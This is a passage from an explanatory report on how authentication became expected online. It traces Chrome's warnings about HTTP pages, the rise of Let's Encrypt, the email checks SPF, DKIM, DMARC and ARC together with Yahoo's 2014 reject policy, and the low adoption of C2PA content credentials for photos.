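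The mark was milder than the proposal's word "non-secure" suggests. It was grey, and phones showed only a small information symbol because they had no room for the words. By Chew's standard, it still came much too early. Because the share was 76%, Android users saw the symbol on about a quarter of the pages they loaded, nearly five times the highest rate Chew would have accepted.

Chrome began removing its positive security indicators in 2018. Schechter (2018) argued in *Evolving Chrome's security indicators* that people should expect the web to be safe and that the browser should warn them only when something is wrong. Chrome dropped the word "Secure" in September 2018, when Android was still short of the 85% the proposal had set for this step. In October, Chrome began showing a red "Not secure" when someone typed into an HTTP page. Google announced in 2023 that a neutral "tune" icon would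 replace the padlock, according to gHacks' *Google Chrome to enable HTTPS-first by default for all users*.

Chrome reversed the meaning of an unmarked page in under two years. In 2016 an address bar without a label usually meant HTTP, and by the end of 2018 it meant HTTPS. The Chrome team marked all HTTP pages before it removed the "Secure" label, because otherwise an unmarked HTTP page would have looked like a secure one.

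In its 2014 plan, the team intended to eventually give every HTTP page the same red mark as broken HTTPS, but Chromium lists no target date for that step.

### Free certificates and the effect of the warnings

In 2015 a site owner who wanted HTTPS usually had to buy a certificate. The five largest certificate authorities charged an average of $178 a year for a single domain, and $766 for a certificate that also covered its subdomains, according to FOSSlife's *Open Source Success*. The owner then had to install the certificate by hand and remember to replace it before it expired. Several people who replied to the 2014 proposal said that warnings would be unfair unless that changed.

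Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate authority set up by Mozilla, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and other partners, opened to the public in December 2015 and issues certificates for free. Software on the site's server requests a certificate, and Let's Encrypt replies with a test that only someone in control of the domain can pass, such as placing a particular file at a particular address on the site. If the site passes, Let's Encrypt issues the certificate, and the software installs it and later renews it without any help from the owner. Aas, Barnes and colleagues (2019), in *Let's Encrypt*, stress that automation removes both the labour and the configuration errors of doing the job by hand. Developers of web server programs, large hosting companies and makers of connected devices built the process into their products, so many owners got HTTPS without asking for it.

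Let's Encrypt had issued one million certificates by March 2016, was issuing a million a day by September 2018 and was often issuing ten million a day by late 2025 (Let's Encrypt, 2025). By January 2019, according to the abstract of *Let's Encrypt*, it had issued 538 million certificates for 223 million domain names and had more valid certificates than all other browser-trusted authorities combined.

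Other companies also promoted HTTPS. In August 2014 Google began to favour HTTPS sites in its search results, much as Chew would later suggest. Cloudflare gave free certificates to the two million sites on its network the next month, and in 2015 the Chrome team proposed to deny HTTP pages access to a visitor's location and camera. A few large sites could also raise the overall HTTPS share. Schechter reports that the share in Japan rose from 31% to 55% in a year when Rakuten, Yahoo Japan and other big sites switched.

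The effect of the warnings is hard to isolate because so many other causes were at work, but the dates allow a rough test. In the Firefox figures that Cloudflare collected, the HTTPS share rose from 32.3% when Palmer posted the proposal to 44.8% when Schechter announced the first warning in September 2016, or about 0.6 points a month. Over the next 16 months it rose to 69.9%, or about 1.5 points a month. The pace had not changed in the first nine months after Let's Encrypt opened. This timing is consistent with site owners switching to HTTPS because they expected a warning. It is also consistent with a delayed effect of free certificates, because Let's Encrypt was still small in early 2016 and grew fastest as the warnings spread.

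Google reported in April 2017 that the share of desktop page visits going to HTTP pages with password or card fields had fallen by 23% in the about three months since Chrome 56 began to warn about such pages. Over roughly the same period, the share of all Firefox page loads that used HTTP fell from 48.1% to 43.7%, a drop of about 9%. HTTP use therefore seems to have fallen more than twice as fast on pages that carried a warning as it did overall. But the figures come from two different browsers, and sites that handle passwords had other reasons to switch to HTTPS early, so the warning probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

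Warnings could not have started the move to HTTPS, because half of Chrome's desktop page loads already used it before any warning appeared. Threatpost gave free certificates part of the credit at the time. Google added each later warning only when it judged that adoption was high enough. Adoption probably made each warning tolerable, and the warning probably then hurried the sites that had not yet moved. EFF, the digital-rights group that helped to found Let's Encrypt, likewise called browsers an important part of the push.

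Traffic figures also overstate the share of sites that had moved to HTTPS. In July 2018, when HTTPS carried about three-quarters of Chrome's page loads on Android, 83 of the 100 largest sites used it by default. Of 2,043 sites on a broader list tested a month earlier, only 58% were encrypted by default, according to Internet Monitor's *The Uncertain Effects of HTTPS Adoption on Access to Information Worldwide* (2018). Because most visits go to a few large sites, a browser can show its warning on few page loads even when the warning applies to a large share of small sites.

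### From a mark to a question

Adoption then stalled. Thompson and colleagues, of the Chrome security team, put the HTTPS share at 95–99% by around 2020 and say that progress has largely stopped since. 9to5Google (2023) reported Google's estimate that 5–10% of traffic remained on HTTP. The "Not secure" mark was in place throughout, so whatever its effect before 2020, it did little to move the remaining sites. Josh Aas of Let's Encrypt, quoted in *10 Years of Let's Encrypt Certificates*, describes a similar curve at a lower level, with the global share reaching around 80% after about five years and staying flat since, and the United States close to 95%. Thompson's and Aas's figures probably draw on different samples of users.

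Google also concluded that the mark did too little to protect users. *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* (DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons. Research shows that people often overlook such marks. A browser also has no time to show one when an HTTP address redirects to an HTTPS page, although an attacker can use that moment to send the visitor elsewhere. Most seriously, the mark appears after the connection, when an attacker on the network may already have read or changed the data.

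Chrome's "Always Use Secure Connections" setting, which Google offered as an option in 2022, makes the browser try every connection over HTTPS. If that fails and HTTP seems likely to work, Chrome shows a page explaining that the site does not support a secure connection, with one button to continue and one to go back. In October 2025 Thompson and colleagues announced that this would become the default a year later. In 2026 Google switched it on first for the more than one billion people who had chosen Chrome's stronger protection against dangerous sites, then for everyone by 21 October. Pogorelec (2026), in *Chrome puts insecure sites behind a permission prompt*, relays Google's statement that no other browser does this for all users by default. Safari, Firefox and Edge offer similar warnings as an option.

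Even with 98% HTTPS adoption, warning people about every HTTP page would interrupt them too often. If one page in 50 uses HTTP, someone who opens 100 pages a day would see two warnings. Thompson and colleagues reduced the number by having Chrome remember the user's answer. According to Chromium's *Adapting your website for Chrome’s “Ask-before-HTTP” warning*, Chrome keeps a user's permission for 15 days and renews it on each visit, so a person who reads the same HTTP site every morning may see the warning only once.

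Google tested the warning on a small percentage of users in Chrome 141. The median user saw fewer than one warning a week, and the user at the 95th percentile saw fewer than three. Warnings were even rarer in the rollout, when nearly 95% of desktop users saw none in a given week and fewer than 1% saw three or more. These results answer the worry that Chrome would wear its users out, but they do not show how many people pressed "Continue" without reading or how many attacks the warning stopped.

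Chew's 2014 standard fits this stage much better than it does the earlier ones. On public sites, insecure page loads had fallen below 5% on every platform Google reported, and below 1% on Android and Mac. Chrome's warnings matched Kasting's earlier distinction between passive marks and interruptions, with a small mark at about 75% adoption and an interruption at 97% or more.

Even at that level, most sites that trigger the question are honest and have never set up HTTPS. Thompson and colleagues found that many of the remaining HTTP visits go to addresses that immediately forward to a secure page, which their owners could easily fix. Google can accept so many false alarms because users can dismiss each one with a click, and because the attacker it is guarding against needs only one insecure visit to take over a page.

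### Private addresses

Many HTTP connections go to devices inside a home or an office. The address 192.168.0.1 often leads to a Wi-Fi router's settings page, and "intranet/" may lead to a company's internal site. Because many networks reuse these addresses, no certificate authority can confirm who holds them. Jason Striegel of Google raised the problem in 2014 and asked for a separate category for routers, printers and other home devices. He suggested that each device could make its own certificate and the browser could ask the owner once whether they recognised it.

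Chrome eventually left private addresses out of the new default. Besides the difficulty with certificates, Thompson and colleagues cite the smaller risk, since an attacker would have to be on the same local network. Excluding private addresses from the count raises the HTTPS share from 84% to nearly 97% on Linux and from 95% to 98% on Windows. Most of the apparent gap between Linux and other systems came from people who often visit machines that could not have had a certificate.

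The lack of certificates for private addresses also kept some public pages on HTTP. A router maker may run a public setup page that has to send commands to the customer's router over HTTP. Browsers block such requests from HTTPS pages, so makers had to keep their setup pages on HTTP too. Chrome now asks users whether a page may contact the local network and lifts the block if they agree, so makers can move these pages to HTTPS.

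### Sites that rule out HTTP themselves

A site can use HTTP Strict Transport Security (HSTS) to tell browsers to connect to it only over HTTPS from then on, without waiting for browsers to start warning about HTTP. It sends this instruction in the technical data that comes with each page. According to Chromium, if HTTPS later fails, Chrome does not fall back to HTTP or offer the user that choice, so the visitor sees an error page.

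With HSTS, a site declares itself a signer by telling browsers to connect to it only over HTTPS. Once a bank has sent that instruction, an HTTP page in its name is almost certainly an attack or a fault, so a browser could safely refuse the page even in 2014, when most pages still came over HTTP. Chrome's general warning about HTTP sites had to wait until nearly all other sites had adopted HTTPS, because Chrome had no other way to tell a site that could not use HTTPS from one whose HTTPS someone had removed.

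If the certificate lapses on a site that uses HSTS, returning visitors cannot reach the site until the owner replaces the certificate. A browser learns of the HSTS instruction only on a successful HTTPS visit, so an attacker who intercepts a person's first visit can keep the instruction from arriving. Google removed this weakness for some addresses by building the rule into the browser. By October 2017, Schechter reports, Google had begun to apply HSTS by default to whole top-level domains that it runs, including .foo and .dev. Anyone who registers a name ending in .dev therefore needs a certificate before a visitor's browser will open the site.

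## How mail services came to refuse unauthenticated email

Anyone who sends an email can write any address on its "From" line, and the original mail protocols include no way to check it. Mail operators have since added three checks, called SPF, DKIM and DMARC. The third also lets the owner of a domain declare that all its mail is authenticated, much as a website can rule out HTTP with HSTS. A mail service can therefore doubt a message that fails either because most honest mail passes or because the domain's owner has said that all of its mail does. Yahoo relied on the second reason in 2014, when it asked other services to refuse failing mail sent in its name. Google relied mainly on the first when it began to mark, and later to refuse, unauthenticated mail from everyone.

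### One message, three checks

Suppose a bank that owns the domain bank.example emails a customer a notice from alerts@bank.example. The message carries two sender addresses. The customer sees the one on the From line. The other, the return address, tells servers where to report a failed delivery, and most people never look at it.

The customer's mail service first runs the Sender Policy Framework (SPF) check. The bank uses the DNS, the internet's public directory of domain names, to publish a list of the servers that may send its mail. The mail service looks up the list for the domain in the message's return address and checks whether the delivering server is on it.

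The customer's mail service next checks the notice's DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) signature. Before the notice left the bank, the bank's server signed the body and some of the header lines, then added the signature and the name of the signing domain to the header. The mail service fetches the public key from that domain's DNS records and uses it to verify the signature. DKIM needs no certificate authority or trust list, because only someone who controls a domain's records can publish a key there.

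A forger who registers a domain can pass both checks by listing their own server and signing with their own key, and still write alerts@bank.example on the From line, because neither check compares its result with that line. Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC) adds this comparison. A message passes if SPF or DKIM succeeds for a domain that matches the one on the From line. The match is usually "relaxed", so a signature from mail.bank.example counts for bank.example. Domain owners can require an identical name, but Herr and Levine (2026) report in *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)*, the current text of the standard, that nearly all of them find the relaxed match sufficient. If a message with the bank's address fails, the mail service can consult the bank's DMARC record, where the bank states how it would like services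 to handle such mail.

A DMARC pass shows only that the domain's owner allowed its use, and that owner may be a spammer. DMARC also covers only the exact domain, so it does not stop a forger from writing "Your Bank" as the display name beside an unrelated address, or from registering a domain that looks like the bank's.

### Broken signatures, missing signatures and ADSP

*DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) Signatures* (Crocker, Hansen and Kucherawy, 2011) advises mail services to treat a message with only broken signatures just like a message with none, because signatures can break in transit through no fault of the signer. Someone faking a bank's mail gains nothing by attaching a broken signature, since they can leave the signature out or sign with another domain. If mail services punished broken signatures more than missing ones, they would mostly punish honest senders whose mail changed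 on the way, and would give those senders a reason not to sign.

Vik made much the same objection to Chrome's full-page warnings for broken HTTPS. Palmer's reason for keeping the warnings was the risk to stored login data. That reason does not apply to email, because a service that checks an incoming message has not sent the sender anything secret.

Crocker and colleagues are nearly as cautious about missing signatures. They think it reasonable to give unauthenticated mail no trust and no good reputation, but they warn that refusing mail only because it lacks a valid signature "would cause severe interoperability problems", meaning that honest mail would stop arriving. They do accept refusal when, for example, two parties have agreed beforehand to exchange only signed mail. Nearly all honest mail between those parties is signed, so a missing signature is strong evidence of forgery.

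In 2009 the IETF, which publishes internet standards, had tried to let domain owners make that kind of agreement with everyone at once. Under Author Domain Signing Practices (ADSP), an owner could publish a DNS record stating that it signed all its mail and, with the setting "discardable", invite other services to throw unsigned mail away. Crocker (2013), one of the editors of the DKIM standard, asked the IETF to retire ADSP because hardly anyone used it. John Levine, who had helped write ADSP, supported the request and called ADSP "basically an experiment that failed" in *Last Call* (Levine, 2013).

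*Change the status of ADSP (RFC 5617) to Historic* (IETF, 2013) cites evidence of harm among its reasons for retiring ADSP. Some owners of high-value domains published "discardable" while people with addresses there were posting to mailing lists. When the lists forwarded those posts, services that checked ADSP refused them. The list software took the refusals to mean that the recipients' addresses had stopped working, and unsubscribed the recipients. The IETF also found that senders and mail services usually gave each other assurances about signing privately, without ADSP.

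By then, as Crocker noted, DMARC served the same purpose and many more services had adopted it. Its designers kept the public declaration, accepted SPF as a second way to pass, and gave domain owners reports on mail sent in their name, but they did not solve the mailing-list problem.

### What a domain's owner declares

A DMARC record contains one of three policies for mail that fails the check.

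| Policy | What the owner declares about failing mail | What receiving services should do under the 2026 standard |
|---|---|---|
| none | No preference | Handle it as they would have without the policy |
| quarantine | It is suspicious, though it may be genuine | Keep it out of the inbox, if they choose to honour the request |
| reject | The use of the domain is not valid | Refuse it only if other evidence agrees, and otherwise treat it as under quarantine |

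If a matching SPF or DKIM pass counts as a signature, a domain owner that publishes a DMARC policy of quarantine or reject becomes a declared signer. DMARCguard, an email-security vendor, scanned about 5.5 million domains through 2026 and found that 12.8% had published one of these policies. The scan counts each domain once, however much mail it sends, so it does not show what share of mail the policies cover.

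A mail service can treat unauthenticated mail in a bank's name as suspect without waiting for the other seven in eight domains to adopt DMARC. As with the broadcaster that signs everything it delivers, the likelihood ratio depends only on mail that claims to come from the bank. If 99.9% of the bank's real messages pass and every forgery fails, then failure is 1,000 times as likely for a forgery as for a real message.

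The ratio depends on how much of its own mail the bank signs. If a forgotten supplier sends 5% of the bank's mail from other servers without the bank's signature, the honest signing rate is 95% and the ratio falls to 20. Owners can find such suppliers through the reports that mail services send them, normally every day, which summarize the messages that used their domain and whether they passed. An owner can publish a policy of none, read the reports, and repair each honest source that fails. Herr and Levine require owners to finish these repairs before they publish a stricter policy, and warn that it may take many months to be sure the repairs are complete.

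Some services refuse a message as soon as SPF fails, before they receive its DKIM signature, if the owner has requested this in its SPF record. They may refuse genuine mail that would have passed on that signature. The reports don't include these refusals, so the owner will think more of its genuine mail arrives than really does.

### Yahoo's reject policy and the mailing lists

Most legitimate mail was already authenticated when the first large mail service made a strict declaration. In December 2013 Google announced that 91.4% of non-spam messages to Gmail users came from senders that used SPF or DKIM (The Next Web, 2013). *Google says it's getting the better of spam and phishing mails* (Khedekar, 2013) reported 89.1% for SPF and 76.9% for DKIM. Neither check requires the authenticated domain to match the From line, so the share that would have passed DMARC was probably lower. Many services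 were also ready to act on a declaration. Bird's *Yahoo's bold move changing DMARC policy from report to reject* reported that DMARC covered 85% of mailboxes in the United States and 60% worldwide.

In early April 2014 Yahoo changed the policy for yahoo.com from none to reject. Levine wrote in CircleID's *Yahoo Addresses a Security Problem by Breaking Every Mailing List in the World* (2014) that, as he understood it, criminals had been posing as Yahoo administrators in mail to Yahoo's users, and had started sending that mail from outside after Yahoo chased them off its own servers.

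Other services began to refuse real mail as well. Mailing-list software sends each post from its own server with its own return address, so SPF no longer succeeds for the author's domain. It usually also adds a tag to the subject or a footer to the body, which breaks the author's DKIM signature. When a member of Levine's church wrote to its list from a yahoo.com address, Gmail, Hotmail, Comcast and Yahoo all refused the message. Such refusals could get innocent subscribers at Gmail or Hotmail removed from the list, as under ADSP. Levine's lists used SPF and DKIM and had never sent spam. Engineers had long assumed that large services would recognise such lists and accept their mail, but Levine concluded that this assumption was wrong.

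A Yahoo spokesperson, quoted in MarTech's *Email Senders Stymied By Yahoo's Adoption Of Anti-Spoofing Measure*, called Yahoo's DMARC change an experiment that might cause trouble for a small percentage of users. Crocker (2014), in *Yahoo DMARC breakage*, thought Yahoo had known exactly what would happen because its staff had helped develop DMARC. Yahoo later wrote that the change affected about 30,000 email sending services and that the adjustment they needed was "not terribly difficult to implement". Miles Fidelman, who ran mailing lists, quoted that passage to other network operators and compared the change to a denial-of-service attack. Laszlo (2014) replied that Yahoo did not want such messages and had made that clear.

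Grooten (2014), in *Yahoo's DMARC policy wreaks havoc among mailing lists*, favoured Al Iverson's mundane explanation that too few people still used mailing lists for Yahoo to worry about them when criminals were abusing its domain so heavily.

That reasoning can be right on average and wrong for the lists. Suppose, for illustration, that 10,000 messages arrive in yahoo.com's name, and that 1,000 of them are forged and all fail authentication. If 1% of the 9,000 genuine messages also fail, services that honour the policy refuse 1,090 messages, about 92% of them forgeries. But nearly all of the 90 genuine messages refused come from people who post to lists or send through outside companies. A list that alters every post makes genuine and forged posts fail alike, so the likelihood ratio for its mail is about 1 and a failure is no evidence of forgery.

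Yahoo suffered little from these mistakes. Much of the harm fell on list operators and on subscribers at other services, who had no say in the policy. AOL made the same change later in April. *Yahoo to Expand Use of Strict DMARC Policy* (2015), a notice from DMARC.org, the group that promotes the standard, reports that the two companies' policies immediately blocked millions of fraudulent messages. It also reports that they disrupted long-standing uses of email, sometimes with no quick fix, and that these uses made up a tiny percentage of the companies' mail. In August 2014 the IETF formed a working group on the problem.

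Levine advised list operators to suspend posting by yahoo.com addresses, tell Yahoo users to open an account elsewhere, or replace the author's address on the From line. The Apache Software Foundation, which runs mailing lists for open-source projects, altered messages on roughly half of its lists. According to Apache's *DMARC filtering on lists that munge messages*, the foundation began adding ".INVALID" to the addresses of Yahoo users so that their posts would no longer fall under Yahoo's policy. Alessandro Vesely, commenting on Levine's article, was surprised to see this remedy return, because engineers had discussed it many times under ADSP and seemed to have concluded that it would create more problems than it solved.

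According to Herr and Levine, all mailing-list software now has some workaround of this kind. Some programs put the list's address on the From line, and others turn the author's address into a longer one at the list's domain. The posts pass DMARC because they now come from the list's domain, so subscribers can no longer learn anything about the author from the check.

The IETF published the revised DMARC standard on 20 May 2026, together with two companion documents on reporting. *IETF Publishes Updated DMARC Specification* (2026) notes that DMARC is now on the IETF's Standards Track, whereas the 2015 version was only informational. Yahoo's decision would have breached the revised standard's advice that domains whose users might post to mailing lists should not publish reject. An owner that still wants to should first publish none for at least a month, then quarantine for at least another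 month, and compare the results, whereas Yahoo went straight from none to reject.

Herr and Levine also forbid mail services to refuse a message solely because its domain has published a reject policy. A service should look at other evidence, such as the sending patterns of the domain's authenticated mail, and treat the message as suspicious if there is none. They admit that few services take such care with mail that arrives indirectly, and doubt that anything they write will change that.

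### Forwarding and the ARC experiment

Forwarding can break authentication even when no mailing list is involved. Herr and Levine give the example of a bank customer whose address is jones@alumni.example.edu. The university's server forwards each message to the customer's real mailbox, and since that server is not on the bank's list of approved servers, SPF usually fails. The DKIM signature generally stays valid as long as nobody alters the message. Domain owners that publish a reject policy must therefore sign their mail with DKIM.

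Many forwarding systems alter messages, and Adams and Levine (2026), in *Reclassifying ARC as Historic*, give footers, list tags and changes of encoding as examples. They also say that no sender could list every possible forwarder in its SPF record, because there are countless forwarders and the sender controls none of them.

In 2019 the IETF published the Authenticated Received Chain (ARC) as an experimental remedy. A server that handles a message in transit records the result of its own authentication checks and signs that record. Suppose the church's list server receives a post from a yahoo.com address. It finds Yahoo's signature valid and records this result, then adds its footer, signs, and sends the post on. Gmail finds Yahoo's signature broken, but it can see from the list's signed record that the signature was valid when the post arrived there.

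Gmail then has to decide whether to trust the ARC record. A spammer's server can record a valid signature for every message it invents, and the spammer's ARC signature will still verify. The record also doesn't show what an intermediary changed. A mail service would therefore need a reputation system covering every forwarder on the internet, and Adams and Levine report that attempts to build one failed during the ten years of the experiment. Even the early adopters kept lists of intermediaries whose records they would accept. ARC worked best inside a single organisation, where the operator already trusted its own servers.

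Adams and Levine want the IETF to retire ARC and carry its useful parts into DKIM2, a proposed successor to DKIM that would sign the source and destination of each message. In its 2026 charter, reproduced in *Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting & Conformance (dmarc) Internet Drafts*, the DMARC working group set November 2026 as the target for retiring ARC, on the grounds that it had neither noteworthy uptake nor sufficient impact. Seth (2026), a participant in the discussion, thought it would be a mistake to retire a standard that is "clearly in use and valuable" before mail services had supplied data on it. DMARCguard lists iCloud, Gmail and Microsoft 365 among the services that use ARC in some way.

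The disagreement over ARC is partly about what counts as success. Google's *Check if your Gmail message is authenticated* describes one use that requires little trust in the forwarder. If a forwarded message passes SPF or DKIM but its ARC record shows an earlier failure, Gmail treats the message as unauthenticated. A dishonest forwarder has no reason to record a failure, so Gmail can believe a recorded failure more readily than a recorded pass. To rescue legitimate mail that fails authentication after forwarding, a receiver has to believe a recorded pass. ARC has helped with this mainly between parties that already trusted each other, and mailing lists still rewrite the From line.

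### From a question mark to refusal

DMARC policies cover only the domains whose owners have published them. For all other mail, a service has to judge how suspicious missing authentication is by how common authentication is in general. Google began with a mild warning in August 2016, when Gmail started showing a question mark in place of the sender's picture if a message passed neither SPF nor DKIM (Google, *Making email safer with new security warnings in Gmail*, 2016).

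If about 91.4% of non-spam mail was still authenticated, as in 2013, the question mark appeared on roughly 9% of non-spam messages, a much smaller share than Chrome's later mark on HTTP pages covered at its start. If no forger authenticated, a forged message would have been about 12 times as likely as a non-spam one to lack authentication. The actual ratio was lower, because a forger needed only a domain of their own to avoid the question mark.

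In 2022 Google began to require some form of authentication for all mail to Gmail addresses. Google later reported in *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* that the number of unauthenticated messages Gmail users received had since fallen by 75%. That drop includes both messages whose senders set up authentication and messages that Gmail stopped delivering.

In February 2024 Google and Yahoo introduced stricter rules for bulk senders. Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* sets the threshold at 5,000 messages a day to Gmail accounts. Senders above it must authenticate their mail, avoid sending unwanted messages and make it easy to unsubscribe. According to Twilio, which sends mail for businesses, Yahoo requires both SPF and DKIM at any volume and adds DMARC above 5,000 messages a day. Marcel Becker of Yahoo, cited by Mailgun, advised against focusing on the number and said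 that any organisation that regularly sends mass messages should consider itself a bulk sender. Microsoft followed in 2025, and Misle (2026) lists it with Google and Yahoo among the companies able to impose such requirements on the industry.

Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* reports Google's figures for the effect of the rules: a 65% fall in unauthenticated messages to Gmail users, 265 billion fewer such messages in 2024, and a 50% rise in the number of bulk senders following good security practice. If the first two figures describe the same fall, about 408 billion unauthenticated messages would have reached Gmail users without the rules, and about 143 billion still did.

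Valimail, which sells DMARC services, also counted 2.5 million domains that newly published authentication or DMARC records in the first 60 days of 2024. The surge came right around the deadline, so the evidence that the rules caused it is stronger than the evidence that Chrome's warnings moved websites to HTTPS. The count doesn't measure how many of the new records were correct, or how many of the domain owners later published a quarantine or reject policy.

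Since November 2025, Google has enforced its rules for bulk senders more strictly, with temporary and permanent refusals. After a temporary refusal, the sending server tries again later, so the sender notices a delay before losing any mail. After a permanent refusal, the server stops trying and reports the failure. Google now warns on its help page that unauthenticated messages of any kind are "very likely to get rejected". It adds that authentication alone does not guarantee delivery, because spammers can authenticate too.

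A browser warns the reader, but when a mail service openly refuses a message, the notice goes to the sender's server, and only the sender can fix the problem. Herr and Levine suggest that services include the word "DMARC" in the refusal so that the sender can find the cause. Some services instead accept a message that fails authentication and silently delete it, so an honest sender may never learn that anything went wrong.

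Because the full rules apply by volume, they reached the largest senders first. This order is effective because each large sender that sets up authentication adds many authenticated messages at once, and it usually has staff or a contractor to do the work. Most legitimate bulk mail is soon authenticated, so a mail service can treat an unauthenticated message in a big retailer's name as probably forged. A missing authentication is much weaker evidence of forgery when the message is in a village club's name.

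Small senders still have to meet Google's basic requirement and Yahoo's rules on SPF and DKIM, but they often have no one who knows how to set them up. In Mailgun's global survey, 36.9% of senders said they were not familiar with the new 2024 requirements.

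## How far signed photos and videos have spread

In a crawl of news sites up to July 2026, about one image in 450 carried a Content Credential. The most frequent signer was OpenAI, whose credentials identify pictures as AI-made. Authentication was far more common in email when Gmail first marked unauthenticated messages, since about nine in ten legitimate messages probably already passed a check.

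### From the camera to the reader's screen

When a camera that supports Content Credentials takes a picture, it writes a set of statements about the file, which the C2PA standard calls assertions. The standard defines 20 kinds and lets makers add their own, but an ordinary record needs only a list of actions, such as "created" or "edited", and a hash that ties the record to the file. The camera gathers the assertions into a single structure, called the claim, and signs it with its private key. The assertions, claim and signature form the manifest, which the camera stores inside the picture file.

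A photographer working without an internet connection can't get the dated stamp that keeps a signature valid after its certificate expires. Software can add the stamp later, but only before the certificate expires. The certificate records a security level, which reflects how well the maker protects the signing key and the software around it.

At the newspaper, an editor crops the picture in a program that supports the C2PA standard. The crop changes the pixels, so the camera's hash no longer matches. The program therefore writes a second manifest, which lists the camera's picture as its parent, records the crop, and has its own hash and signature. The camera's manifest stays in the file as history. A reader's software can check the newspaper's manifest in full, but it can't recheck the camera's hash without the uncropped picture. Under C2PA, the editing program checks the camera's manifest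 when the editor opens the picture and stores the result, so the reader relies on the newspaper's software for everything that happened before the crop.

Whoever signs a new manifest also implicitly vouches for any edits missing from the picture's history, such as a crop the editor made in an old program that ignores credentials before opening the picture in a newer one.

When a reader receives the picture, the viewing software checks the signature and the hash, and looks for the signer's certificate authority on its trust list. C2PA recommends showing the result in four layers. The first is a small pin-shaped icon that shows a record exists. Clicking it opens a summary with the signer's name and, if the record includes them, the time of signing and how the file was made. Another click shows the full history, including edits and source files. The fourth layer, usually in a separate tool,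 gives journalists, lawyers and forensic experts the complete technical data.

### Camera records and AI records

A picture from an image generator goes through the same steps, but its "created" action records a different source. World Privacy Forum gives the example wording "Digital capture sampled from real life" for photographs, and "Pure algorithmic media" and "Edited using Generative AI" for material that an AI system made or altered. A valid credential from a trusted signer can therefore identify a picture as either a photograph or AI-generated.

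The total number of signed pictures is a poor guide to how suspicious an unsigned one should look, because it combines signatures from cameras with signatures from AI generators. A missing signature becomes stronger evidence of a fake as cameras sign more genuine pictures, but weaker evidence as generators label more AI images.

Many files combine camera images with AI-generated pixels, such as a street photo from which the photographer has removed a lamp post with an AI tool. C2PA discourages labeling these files "Made with AI" because the label doesn't show whether a generator produced the whole picture or a small detail, and it can make viewers distrust a lightly edited picture.

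C2PA says software should let creators decide whether to include their editing history, but it makes an exception for disclosing the use of generative AI. In that case, the software's maker decides when transparency outweighs the creator's wishes. The record of a genuine photograph depends on consent at more points than the record of a generated image.

### Fifteen images out of 6,845

IPTC's crawler, Metawatch, checks images from news sites for manifests. By 1 July 2026 it had analysed 6,845 images and found manifests in 15 (0.22%). IPTC lists the signers as OpenAI (six), IPTC itself (four), Adobe (three) and the design service Canva (two), with no camera makers or news publishers among them.

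Four of the 15 images were on IPTC's own website. Without them, the share is about 0.16%. The other 11 images came from seven sites, in Kyrgyzstan, Kazakhstan, Mauritania, Chad, Cameroon, Japan and Nepal. IPTC does not yet read the individual statements in the records, so the crawl can't show whether the five records signed by Adobe and Canva describe edited photographs or AI-generated pictures. Even if all nine records from signers other than OpenAI belong to genuine photographs, the share would be only 0.13%.

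Two of the 15 records failed the check. One had an expired certificate. The other had a picture that no longer matched its hash, which IPTC says typically happens when a content delivery network (a service that stores and serves copies of a site's files) recompresses the image.

The sample is small. If it were random, the true share would probably lie between about 0.1% and 0.4%, but images from the same site tend to pass through the same software, so the uncertainty is wider. The number of signed images rose from four to 15 between 19 May and 15 June while the crawl grew from roughly 4,400 images to 6,800, but the later images may have come from different sites. The crawl also leaves out video, social media and private messages. Its strength is that it examines the files news sites send to readers, so a photograph that lost its signature in the newsroom counts as unsigned, as it should in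 the honest signing rate.

Media Innovation's *来歴情報「C2PA」付き画像は5.8%、生成AI記録ありでも「可能性高い」判定は約4割 Uravation調査* (2026) reports a much higher figure from a newer and larger count, which covers 31,734 checks made with an AI-image checker run by the Japanese company Uravation. In 5.8% of the checks the image had a C2PA record, and in 87.3% it had no record of AI generation, capture or editing. The 5.8% doesn't apply to pictures in general, because people use such a checker when they already wonder whether an image is AI-made. The sample therefore probably contains far more generated pictures, with generators' credentials, than a news site does.

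Uravation's tally also shows that surviving records can reveal AI use that the checker could not confidently detect from an image's appearance. Among images whose records showed the use of generative AI, only 39.9% scored 70 or more when judged by appearance.

Neither count is close to the levels at which browsers acted against unencrypted pages. Chrome took its three main steps, from a first warning about such pages to a prompt asking permission to load them, when HTTPS carried about 50%, 76% and 97% of page loads. The 0.22% share in IPTC's crawl would have to grow about 230-fold to reach the first of these levels. In the formula for a missing signature, that share gives a likelihood ratio of 1.002. Uravation's 5.8% would give 1.06, but only if every record described a genuine photograph and no forger signed anything.

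### Why the honest signing rate is so low

A genuine picture reaches the viewer with a valid signature only if the photographer's device can sign, signing is on, and the signature stays intact along the way. The share of genuine pictures that arrive with a valid signature, called the honest signing rate, is the product of the shares that meet each condition, each taken from the pictures that met the previous ones. For example, if 20% of genuine pictures come from devices that can sign, signing is on for half of those, and 10% of the signed pictures keep their signatures, the rate is 1%. If every device could sign and nothing else changed, the rate would still be only 5%.

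The total can be high only if all three shares are high. If the shares were equal, each would have to exceed 91% for the total to reach Chrome's 76%, and 98% for it to reach 95%.

### Phones and cameras that sign

The Content Authenticity Initiative, an Adobe-funded group that promotes Content Credentials, highlights two products from 2025 in its review *The State of Content Authenticity in 2026*. Google's Pixel 10 phone brought the credentials to ordinary users, and Sony's PXW-Z300 video camera brought them to professional crews. The Pixel's camera app automatically attaches a credential to every JPEG photo, so nearly all of the phone's owners sign their photos.

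Other camera makers have introduced signing on a smaller scale. Leica's M11-P, which went on sale in 2023, was the first camera to sign pictures as it took them. In 2025, Canon introduced a signing system for news organisations that works with its EOS R1 and EOS R5 Mark II. Nikon added signing to the Z6III in August 2025 and suspended the service the next month, after a photographer got the camera to put a valid signature on an image it had not taken. These cameras are expensive, and bystanders rarely carry them.

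C2PA reported that by 14 May 2026, 54 products from 31 companies had passed its assessment and more than 120 other companies had expressed interest. The total is not a count of cameras, because the programme also assesses editing software, AI generators and programs that only read credentials. C2PA advises organisations choosing a product to ask whether it applies credentials by default or only after a user turns on a setting. The default matters as much to the honest signing rate as the number of products, because a thousand phones that sign only when asked may produce fewer signed pictures than a hundred that always sign.

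### Apple's Reference Image

Apple, which calls the iPhone the world's most popular camera, has built its own system, Reference Image, instead of signing pictures under the C2PA standard. It introduced the system with the iPhone 18 Pro and 18 Pro Max in September 2026.

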